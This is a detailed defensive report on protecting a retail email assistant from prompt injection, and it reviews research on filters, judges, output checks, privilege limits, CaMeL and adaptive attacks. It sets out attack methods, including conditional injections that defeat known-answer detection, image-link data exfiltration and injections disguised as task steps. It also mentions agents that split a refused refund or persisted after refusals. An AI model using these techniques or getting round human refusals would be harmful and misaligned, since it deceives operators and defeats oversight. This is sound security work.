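*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that if a classifier checks a 2,000-word document in 402 pieces, a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in the document. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a rate of about 0.0025% per piece. The document's rate is lower if the classifier tends to make the same mistake on neighbouring pieces, but a retailer still can't assume that a rate measured on short messages applies to long ones.

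### A second model as judge

The application can also send the email to a second language model and ask whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the sender isn't entitled to ask for. This judge needs no special training and can take context into account, so it may recognise that the honest customer wants the shop to ignore an email rather than its rules.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on 47,611 texts at the default threshold. The judge missed 17% of attacks, while both classifiers missed more than 90%. False-alarm rates were similar, at 13% for the judge and 10% and 14% for the classifiers. The judge took 3.9 seconds per text on average, and the classifiers took less than 50 milliseconds.

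These rates don't represent a real mailbox, because 88% of the texts were attacks, most of them from BIPIA. Liu also found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught only 10% of attacks in BIPIA at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 69% in AgentDojo. Two judges that Liu built from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught fewer attacks on agents than the best classifiers did. A judge is therefore not always the better filter, especially if the retailer uses a small model to save money.

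A judge that checks for injections can help even if it is the same model as the assistant. *BrowseSafe++* tested 15 models and found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection in a web page, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked about it separately. But the judge's input also includes the attacker's text, so an attacker can write an injection for the judge.

### Repeating a secret key

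Known-answer detection detects injected instructions by exploiting a model's tendency to follow them. The application generates a random key, for example seven letters, and instructs a separate detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the email. If the model returns the key, the application treats the email as clean. If the key is missing, something in the email has probably diverted the model, and the application blocks the email.

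Ordinary models do badly at this. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard version of the model Mistral-7B flagged between 79% and 100% of harmless texts, depending on the task. The developers of the DataSentinel detector retrained the model to obey injected instructions more readily, so that an injection would reliably displace the key. In the paper's tests, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of harmless texts and caught every attack of an established type.

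The method has a structural flaw, because the key and the email are in the same prompt. An attacker can't guess the key, but the attacker's text can refer to it. Choudhary and colleagues wrote an injection that tells the model to repeat the key if the prompt contains a request to do so, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model returns the key, so the email passes. The main model's prompt contains no such request, so it carries out the attacker's task.

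Two probabilities show why retraining can't easily fix this. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model obeys the instruction to repeat the key even though the email contains an injection, and ε₂ the probability that it obeys the injection instead. An ordinary injection goes undetected with probability ε₁. A conditional one goes undetected with probability

ε₁ + ε₂,

because the model outputs the key in both cases. DataSentinel's retraining lowers ε₁ by raising ε₂, which helps against ordinary injections and does great harm against conditional ones.

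The conditional injection extracted the key in 94.8% of 500 tries. Choudhary and colleagues then used it to deliver seven kinds of task, and DataSentinel's detection rate ranged from about 1.5% to 53.5%. The standard model, which flagged nearly everything, missed at most 12% of the same attacks.

DataSentinel's developers could add conditional injections to the training data, but attackers can phrase the condition in endless ways. The training would also have conflicting goals, since the model must follow injections to reveal them but refuse those that ask for the key. Hiding the wording of the detection instruction wouldn't help much, because an attacker could still write text that makes a model respond differently to a request with a fixed answer than to one whose answer depends on the email. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a robust detection model must not depend on following the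 injection, which would make it an ordinary judge.

### Several checks in a row

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the application and the model and combines several lightweight checks. The program receives the prompt in labelled parts and ranks them by source, with the system prompt first, then the developer's template, the user's input and retrieved documents. It searches only the user's input and the documents for attacks, so defensive rules in the system prompt or template can't set off an alarm by mentioning what an attacker might write.

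The first stage searches for typical attack phrases and calculates a risk score, but doesn't block anything by itself. The second looks for text falsely labelled as a higher-ranking part of the prompt, such as a line in an email that begins with "system:", and removes the label before passing the text on. The third blocks the request if it finds a forbidden instruction, such as one to change the output format, in a part that ranks below the system prompt or the developer's template. The mail assistant always has a system prompt, so for the retailer this last stage is a pattern list that covers only untrusted text.

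Alam and colleagues tested the program on 100 attacks and 50 harmless requests. It intercepted every attack, passed every harmless request and took a median of 0.04 milliseconds. But they count an attack as intercepted even if the program only removed a label and passed the rest to the model. They also wrote the test, and the attack they print as an example contains the kind of explicit phrase that the rules are meant to detect. Shire and Kim's list, which works in much the same way, caught 3.5% of a set of attacks taken mostly from other people's collections. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that rewording or encoding an attack could defeat the rules.

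The test is also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 50, since 0.942^50 is about 0.05.

### Searching for what a detector misses

Developers can look for a classifier's blind spots before attackers do. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the security company Palo Alto Networks that automates the search and then retrains the classifier on what it finds.

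HASTE starts from 3,500 known attack prompts, with another 1,000 set aside for the final test. In each round, GPT-4o writes variations on a few of these prompts, and a judge model scores how harmful the answers to the new prompts are. Another program can then reword the prompts or change their punctuation and layout. The classifier then scores them, and HASTE uses the attacks it misses to start the next round.

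Chen, Aranda and colleagues ran the search against an earlier ProtectAI classifier, which was initially 95.9% accurate on the generated test prompts. When each round started only from attacks the classifier had missed and also reworded them, accuracy fell to 37.0% after one round and 31.8% after ten. Rewording attacks without starting only from missed ones lowered accuracy to about 66%.

Retraining the classifier on the results raised its accuracy on the set-aside test from 82.1% to about 93% or 94%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 30% of harmless prompts to about 10% in the versions retrained on missed attacks. Detection rates were already between 93% and 98%, depending on the attack type, and rose by at most six percentage points. On a version of the test with altered wording and layout, false alarms fell from 72% to about 10%, but detection of most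 attack types got worse, in some cases by ten percentage points.

It is unclear how much of this gain required a search for missed attacks, because a classifier retrained on attacks that had only been reworded also reached 94%. Chen, Aranda and colleagues suspect that their final test was too easy to reveal a difference. For the retailer, the remaining false alarms matter more than the last percentage point of accuracy.

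### A thousand false alarms for nine or ten attacks

Suppose a large retailer receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, which would be an excellent result in most of the tests above. Each day, the filter catches nine or ten attacks but also flags about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, the checks take more than 33 hours a day, which is the work of about four full-time employees.

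In general, let b be the share of messages that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

If 0.01% of the messages a retailer filters are attacks, and the filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate messages, only 0.94% of flagged messages are attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection still at 95%, would raise it to 8.7%, so the retailer gains far more from fewer false alarms than from better detection.

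Security teams have known this problem for a long time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the calculation to Axelsson, who applied it to systems that detect network intruders. It also cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Almost half of the alerts were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason, like the honest customer's request to ignore her previous message.

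The same effect appears in tests of prompt-injection filters. Shire and Kim calculate that 89% of their best classifier's alarms would be real if one message in ten were an attack, but only 7% if it were one in a thousand. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false-alarm rate of the frontier models in *BrowseSafe++*, wrongly flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless web pages. At that rate, a judge would wrongly flag 3,800 to 4,800 of the retailer's messages every day.

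Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the filter miss more attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) measured this trade-off for PromptGuard, a predecessor of Prompt Guard 2. The last two columns apply the paper's results to the retailer's 100,000 messages.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Catches per day, out of 10 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% | about 2 | about 2,900 |
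| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% | about 2 | about 1,800 |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% | about 1 | about 1,000 |

Lowering a filter's threshold to catch more attacks can make it flag most harmless texts too. Lan and colleagues set their GPT-5.5 judge's threshold so low that it missed no attack in a calibration set, and it then flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. No reasonable threshold would fix some other errors. Shire and Kim's best classifier scored about a third of the harmless security prompts at 0.9 or higher, and the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed in Lan and colleagues' test had an average score of 0.01.

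A retailer could use a fast classifier for clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a judge. Lan and colleagues tried this with their cautious judge. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the classifiers had to refer about 92% of all texts, and more than 40% of harmless texts were still blocked. The retailer could also use two filters, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and act only when both raise an alarm. The joint rate would be 0.01% if their errors were independent, but Shire and Kim found that pattern lists and classifiers made errors on the same security vocabulary.

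Checking fewer messages helps more. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same calculation for defences against deception, recommends checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose the assistant proposes refunds in reply to 2,000 of the 100,000 messages, and eight of the ten attackers want refunds. A filter applied only to those 2,000 messages would catch seven or eight attacks and raise about 20 false alarms. It would miss the other two attackers, including the one who hid a request for a customer's address in the email about the kettle.

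How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the application does next. The honest customer waits a little longer if it forwards her email to staff, but she may never get her refund if it deletes the email.

### Checking for known secrets

If the hostile email passes every input filter and the assistant drafts a reply containing the other customer's address, an output filter can still stop the reply.

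The easiest thing to look for is a known string. The retailer keeps a list of passwords, access keys and other text that must never leave the system, and code searches each reply for them. Developers should have already removed these secrets from the prompt, but a key can get back in through a log file or an old email thread. This check rarely raises a false alarm, because there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible strings of 20 letters and digits, and an ordinary reply won't contain the retailer's access key by chance.

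Such a check is much easier to build than a good input filter, which has to recognise any text that might manipulate the model, in any wording or language, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The output check only has to recognise a short list of strings that the retailer chose, however an attacker got the model to produce them. It is also a deterministic control, because the code only compares characters. In tests by Deep and colleagues, filtering answers in program code was the only defence that held.

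A simple list of secrets won't work for customer records, which are too numerous and too ordinary. A reply to the honest customer has to include her own order number, which would be a leak in a reply to anyone else. Because the application can identify the order an email concerns, program code can compare every email address, phone number, postcode and order number in the draft with that customer's record, and hold the reply if any of them belongs to someone else. This check would catch the address in the reply about the kettle.

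Developers can also detect leaks by putting a random string with no other use, often called a canary, into the system prompt and having the output filter stop any answer that contains it. The random tag around the shop's rules can serve this purpose, since the model should never output it. Developers can also add a fictitious customer to the database. No genuine request concerns her, so a reply with her name suggests that someone has got the assistant to search through other people's records. These markers only reveal leaks that include them, so the filter may miss an attacker who gets the model to output just one paragraph of the system prompt.

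### Formats, links and later code

Because the assistant's output has a fixed format, the output filter can use program code to reject an unknown action, an order number that doesn't exist, or a refund amount that isn't a number. The code can then rerun the model or hand the email to staff. The text of a reply is harder to check because it has no fixed form. To catch offensive remarks or unauthorised promises, the retailer would need a classifier or a judge, which would raise false alarms just as on the input side.

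When the model's whole answer is a single label, such as "complaint" or "question", the application can also check the probability the model gave that label. An injection often leaves the model less confident. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tested this on classifiers of short texts such as news items. With a threshold chosen to flag 10% of unmanipulated answers, between 32% and 45% of manipulated answers still passed in the main run, and between 22% and 35% in a larger one.

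Links need their own check because they can leak data even if the attacker never receives the assistant's answer. Suppose the hostile email makes the assistant hand the case to staff, with a note that includes an image from the attacker's website. The image's web address ends with the other customer's name and street. When an employee opens the note, the browser requests the image without anyone clicking on it, which sends those details to the attacker's server.

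To prevent this, the application can remove all images from the model's output and allow links only to the shop's own website and a few others. The same rule keeps most phishing links out of replies to customers. The list of allowed sites has to be short and carefully chosen, because some websites redirect visitors to any address that a link specifies. The rule does not stop replies that ask the customer to call a fraudster's phone number.

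Finally, any program that uses the model's output has to treat it as untrusted, because an attacker may have determined what it contains. If the assistant returns an order number and the code pastes it straight into a database command, an attacker can carry out an SQL injection through the model. Parameterised queries prevent this, as they do with any other input. A web page that displays the assistant's notes has to convert characters such as angle brackets so that the browser shows them as text instead of running them as code. Converting characters could not have protected Cline's sorting job, because that job was meant to run the model's commands.

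### What output filters miss

Exact matching fails when the secret changes form. An attacker can ask the model to spell a password backwards, put a space after every letter, encode it in base64, or give half of it in one reply and half in the next. The filter can reverse some of these changes by removing spaces and decoding common notations before it searches. But the attacker can invent a new encoding, so filtering outputs is as open-ended as filtering inputs.

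Paraphrases are even harder to filter, because much of what the retailer wants to protect isn't a fixed string. Suppose the 20-euro threshold for photos is still in the system prompt. The assistant could reveal it without repeating a sentence from the prompt, either by stating it in another language or by answering "yes" when a fraudster asks whether a 19-euro claim needs no photo. A judge might recognise the translation as a leak, but would probably pass the "yes", since an honest customer could ask the same question. Moving the threshold into program code would prevent this leak, but not every rule can be moved there.

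The refund itself is the most difficult case. The sender of the first email could leave out the hidden text and falsely claim that the kettle arrived cracked. The input filters would find only an ordinary request, and the output would look exactly like the refund the honest customer should receive. To tell the two apart, the retailer needs evidence from outside the text, such as the returned kettle or the sender's earlier claims. Otherwise, it has to limit what the assistant may pay out without approval.

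## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Hardened prompts and filters make successful injections rarer, but the damage a successful one can do depends mostly on the ordinary program code around the model. David C advises designers to work out the worst case by imagining that the attacker can use the model's tools directly. He would put more effort into deterministic controls on the system's actions than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

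In the worst case, a stranger could freely use the mail assistant's lookups, replies and refunds. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls such surplus power "excessive agency". Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that OWASP moved it from sixth to third place in its 2026 list for language models.

### Fewer permissions and firmer limits

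Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions that its task requires. The assistant needs access only to the orders of the customer who is writing, so the developers change the lookup to return an order only if it belongs to the sender. The hidden text in the email about the kettle may still make the model request another customer's order, but the lookup will not return it. This works only if the application can verify who the sender is. Because senders can forge an email address, the shop should make customers log in before the assistant discloses personal details.

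The refund limit belongs in the payment service, which is a separate program. A limit on each refund isn't enough, since 100 refunds of 50 euros cost 5,000 euros. The service should also check that the total refunded on an order doesn't exceed the order's price, and that the money goes back to the card that paid. Finally, it can set a daily budget for automatic refunds. A budget of 3,000 euros caps what an injection can cost the shop in automatic refunds each day. However, an attacker who uses up the budget delays honest customers' refunds.

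The assistant also needs its own accounts for the database and the payment service. If it used an employee's login, it would have all of that employee's permissions, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had taken an action. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance from American, British and other cybersecurity agencies that also recommends treating agents as "distinct principals". Separate accounts help less if they share other resources, such as the cache that Cline's two jobs used.

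All these checks are useless if the agent can reach the payment function by another route. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) therefore lets only one trusted program, the executor, carry out actions. The agent proposes an action, and a gateway adds the caller's identity and writes out the complete request in a fixed form. A policy program then approves or rejects that exact request, identified by a keyed checksum. Before acting, the executor recalculates the checksum. It refuses the request if any detail, such as the recipient, has changed, or if the approval is too old or has already been used.

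SecureClaw also replaces sensitive data with short summaries and reference numbers before the model sees it. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the whole system cut the success rate of 629 attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%.

David C recommends logging tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and failed calls can reveal their early attempts. An email that makes the assistant request three strangers' orders is therefore worth investigating, even though the lookup blocked all three requests.

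### Privileges that fall with the text

David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads a customer's email, it may do only what she could do herself on the shop's website, such as view her orders or file a claim. She can't pay herself a refund, so the assistant can't pay her one either. It files the claim, and program code decides whether to pay automatically, based on the price, the delivery record and her earlier claims.

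The rule also covers situations the developers never considered. If an employee asks for a summary of a customer's emailed complaint, the assistant has the employee's permissions until it opens the email and the customer's permissions afterwards. If it then reads a note from the courier, it should keep only the permissions that the customer and courier share. These restrictions have to last as long as the text, or anything the model derived from it, remains in the input, so an agent that reads text from many sources will soon be able to do very little.

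Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a looser rule from Tim Kellogg, under which an agent may have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The mail assistant has all three. The retailer could split it into one model that reads emails and another that acts, provided the first can't simply pass the attacker's text to the second.

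### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to arrange such a split in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current models, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

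| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document |
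| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Falsify the text or values that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as the choice of a database query |

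The action selector would suit much of the mail assistant's work. The developers write a list of perhaps eight actions, including "send tracking link", "send returns form", "open damage claim" and "hand over to staff". The model receives the email and this list, and returns one action and an order number. Program code rejects any other output, checks that the order belongs to the sender, performs the action and replies with prewritten text. The model never sees the order record or writes to the customer.

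If the injection in the hostile email about the kettle takes full control of the model, the most the model can do is choose the wrong action, such as sending a returns form instead of opening a claim. It can't disclose another customer's address, because it never receives one and the prewritten reply has no place for it. It can't send a phishing message either.

The drawback is that a customer who asks something unusual, such as whether the kettle works abroad, or who reports two problems in one email, gets an incomplete answer or has to wait for staff. Context minimisation can restore some flexibility. The model first turns the question into a product query. Program code then looks up the facts and removes the email from the model's context, and the model writes an answer from the query and the facts alone.

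Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an ordinary email assistant to lose little usefulness under a fixed plan, since outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. The retailer's assistant is a harder case because it exists to respond to strangers' requests.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a code-then-execute system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the dual-model arrangement that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In that arrangement, a privileged model has access to tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

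Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a returns form to the address in the latest email. The steps below adapt an example from Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python:

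```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the customer's address", email)
send_returns_form(recipient=address)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only output in the format of an email address.
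4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the form, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. This policy might allow any address in the customer database and ask the employee about others.

An injection in the email can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email. But the injection can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original proposal had no protection against this, and CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to provide it.

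### Security and lost usefulness

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in an evaluation by its developers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that two injections succeeded in that evaluation. One replaced payment instructions in a document that the user had told the agent to follow. The other hardly counts, because the agent only quoted hotel reviews whose wording matched the benchmark's test for a successful attack.

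Garby and colleagues then reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Switching the policies on reduced the share of runs it completed from 67% to 37.5% on GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% on MiMo-v2.5. Successful attacks fell from five of 622 to none of 588. On this test, the policies stopped the last few attacks but prevented nearly half of the work that CaMeL could otherwise do. The percentages are rough because there were only 16 different tasks, and three of those required the agent to act on the contents of a file, which strict policies forbid.

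The loss seems to shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on another set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. If one CaMeL agent reads an attacker's email and includes part of it in its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as a trusted request. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted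 all 949 attacks with no protection. They warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against it, so the test doesn't show whether a retailer with a recent model would gain much from CaMeL.

Another successor looks for problems before the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the program into a map of every path it could take and test it against rules. The retailer could write

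AG(refund → approved),

which requires that, at every step of every path, a refund has approval. If some path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and revises the program. The retailer would then learn of a missing approval before the assistant had taken any action. The map simplifies loops, so the check may also reject some safe programs.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer and reports that larger commercial models retained up to 57% of their performance. An attacker could still manipulate the quarantined model's output to push the agent down a different path within its legitimate plan.

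This weakness matters for the mail assistant because CaMeL relies on the request being trustworthy, and most of the assistant's work begins with a stranger's email. The developers can write one fixed program for all emails, in which a quarantined model classifies the complaint and the code follows the matching path. Senders cannot add steps to this program, but what they write still influences which path it takes, so a false damage claim can reach the refund step.

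Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own agent, whose planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. The agent completed 75% of the banking runs on GPT-5.2, and only two of 1,296 attacks across three models succeeded. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a genuine instruction from a false one when the user has told the agent to obey the file.

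### Approval by a person

The retailer could have an employee approve every refund. At three minutes each, 2,000 refunds a day would take 100 hours of work, and tired employees would soon approve them without looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

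*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that they rely heavily on users' approval, and that the only alternative is often a language model that decides in the user's place. That model can also make mistakes, and users may have little control over it.

Asking users for approval less often helps if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can do little harm and so needs less supervision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Reducing prompts this way is safe only if developers have configured the sandbox correctly.

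A refund affects the outside world, so a sandbox can't contain it. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk instead. The mail assistant could look up a sender's own orders without approval, ask the sender to confirm a new delivery address through their account, and refer only refunds above 50 euros to an employee. If there are 40 such refunds a day, checking only those takes two hours instead of 100.

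The employee may still lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the evidence needed to judge an action may not be in the action. If an employee refuses a refund of 80 euros, the assistant might issue two of 40 euros, neither of which needs approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. The payment service should therefore add up all refunds on an order and block further refunds after an employee refuses one.

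### Upkeep and the Agent Control Standard

Someone has to write and maintain all these rules. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. Using two models also adds delay. Neither problem matters much for the mail assistant, because it has only three tools and customers who write emails don't notice a few extra seconds. A company that runs dozens of agents on different platforms has a harder job, because it may have to build the same refund check several times.

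The Agent Control Standard is meant to reduce that work. A group that included the security companies Zenity and Pillar published version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026 (Fogel, 2026, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*). By September, its owners had donated it to OWASP's generative AI project (OWASP, 2026). The standard defines hooks, points in an agent's software where another program can inspect what the agent is doing and apply a rule. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes these rules as portable between agent platforms.

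If platforms adopt the standard, the retailer could write its refund rule once and keep using it after changing supplier. It would still have to choose the limit, identify the customer reliably and make sure no payment can bypass the hook. The standard makes controls easier to install and inspect, but it does not correct a badly chosen rule.

### Misleading summaries

Permission limits don't stop an assistant from misinforming the people who rely on it. Suppose a customer emails a claim for a 400-euro refund on a damaged coffee machine, and hidden text in the email makes the assistant falsely tell staff that the courier has confirmed the damage. An employee reads the note and approves the refund. The assistant has used no forbidden tool, and the payment service has received a valid approval for the right order.

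Employees probably won't notice when an attacker deceives them through an agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that people rarely do. Tallam and Miller suggest checking the assistant's output with another model, but that check has the usual weaknesses of an output filter.

A better remedy is to keep the assistant's note out of the decision as far as possible. Program code can take the price, the courier's record and earlier refunds directly from the shop's databases and show them on the approval screen. It can also show the original email with any hidden text made visible. The employee would then see that the courier never confirmed any damage.

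Some summaries can't be checked against a database. For example, a manager might ask the assistant what 300 customers complained about in their emails last month. The manager can compare the summary with a random sample of those emails, but a small sample may miss a distortion that affects only a few complaints.

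## How the defences hold up against attackers who adapt

Researchers have mostly tested hardened prompts and filters with static attacks, which never change. But if the mail assistant refuses a fraudster's first email, she can reword it, send it from another address, and build on whichever version came closest to getting a refund. Testers at NIST, the US standards agency, concluded from early experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive, because new attacks may still work on a system that blocks the known ones.

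### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations attacked 12 well-known defences in this way. Three of the defences depend on the wording of the prompt: spotlighting, the sandwich defence, and RPO, which optimises a prompt to resist jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. DataSentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as the result of an injection.

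All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores how far it got, keeps the best attempts and uses them for the next proposal. The researchers tried four versions:

- A gradient attack calculates from the model's internals which changes of token would make the desired output more likely.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacking model on its own successes. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each sample.
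- A search attack has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts, while another model grades each one from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted. The table compares the search attack with a static template that comes with AgentDojo. It also shows the median number of tries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search failed.

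| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tries needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
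| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting and the sandwich defence forced the attacker to make about one extra try. The paper's summary gives a sharper contrast, with static attacks succeeding as rarely as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. But the 1% comes from combining spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static template got past spotlighting 28% of the time.

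GPT-5 Mini is a better example of how static tests can mislead. The template attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no added protection. Spotlighting seems to have helped, but the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and warn that results vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.5's perfect record in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues may be similarly misleading.

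Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a step the task required, such as sending a notification before opening a list of participants, rather than telling the agent to ignore its task. Repeating the user's task, as the sandwich defence does, is little help when the injected action looks like part of that task. Filters have trouble too, because the text reads like an ordinary office procedure. An email to the retailer could likewise present sending a message to the attacker as a normal part of handling a damage claim.

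PIGuard resisted best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. It is unclear whether PIGuard would still resist best if someone tuned it to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 without any knowledge of the defence. Once the attacker knew the design, it found injections that behave harmlessly whenever the request is for a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. Choudhary and colleagues defeated DataSentinel with a similar conditional injection.

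The remaining defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and in 98% of cases against RPO. DataSentinel failed every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign with no further protection, compared with 100% against the Llama model it was built from. Meta-SecAlign's training did raise the median number of tries from 14 to 37.

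### People against the search program

The contestants together broke all 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program broke 69%. The comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. An organisation that can't run a competition may therefore get about as much from an automated attacker as from one skilled person, but it shouldn't assume that either has found every weakness.

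The competition also measured how often a single submission succeeded against the same task with and without each defence. On GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded with spotlighting, with a sandwich prompt or with neither. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model weaker. Contestants didn't know which tasks had a defence, and they may have reused texts that had worked on the undefended version. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the share from 11.1% to 0.4%, though people still beat it 69 times in all.

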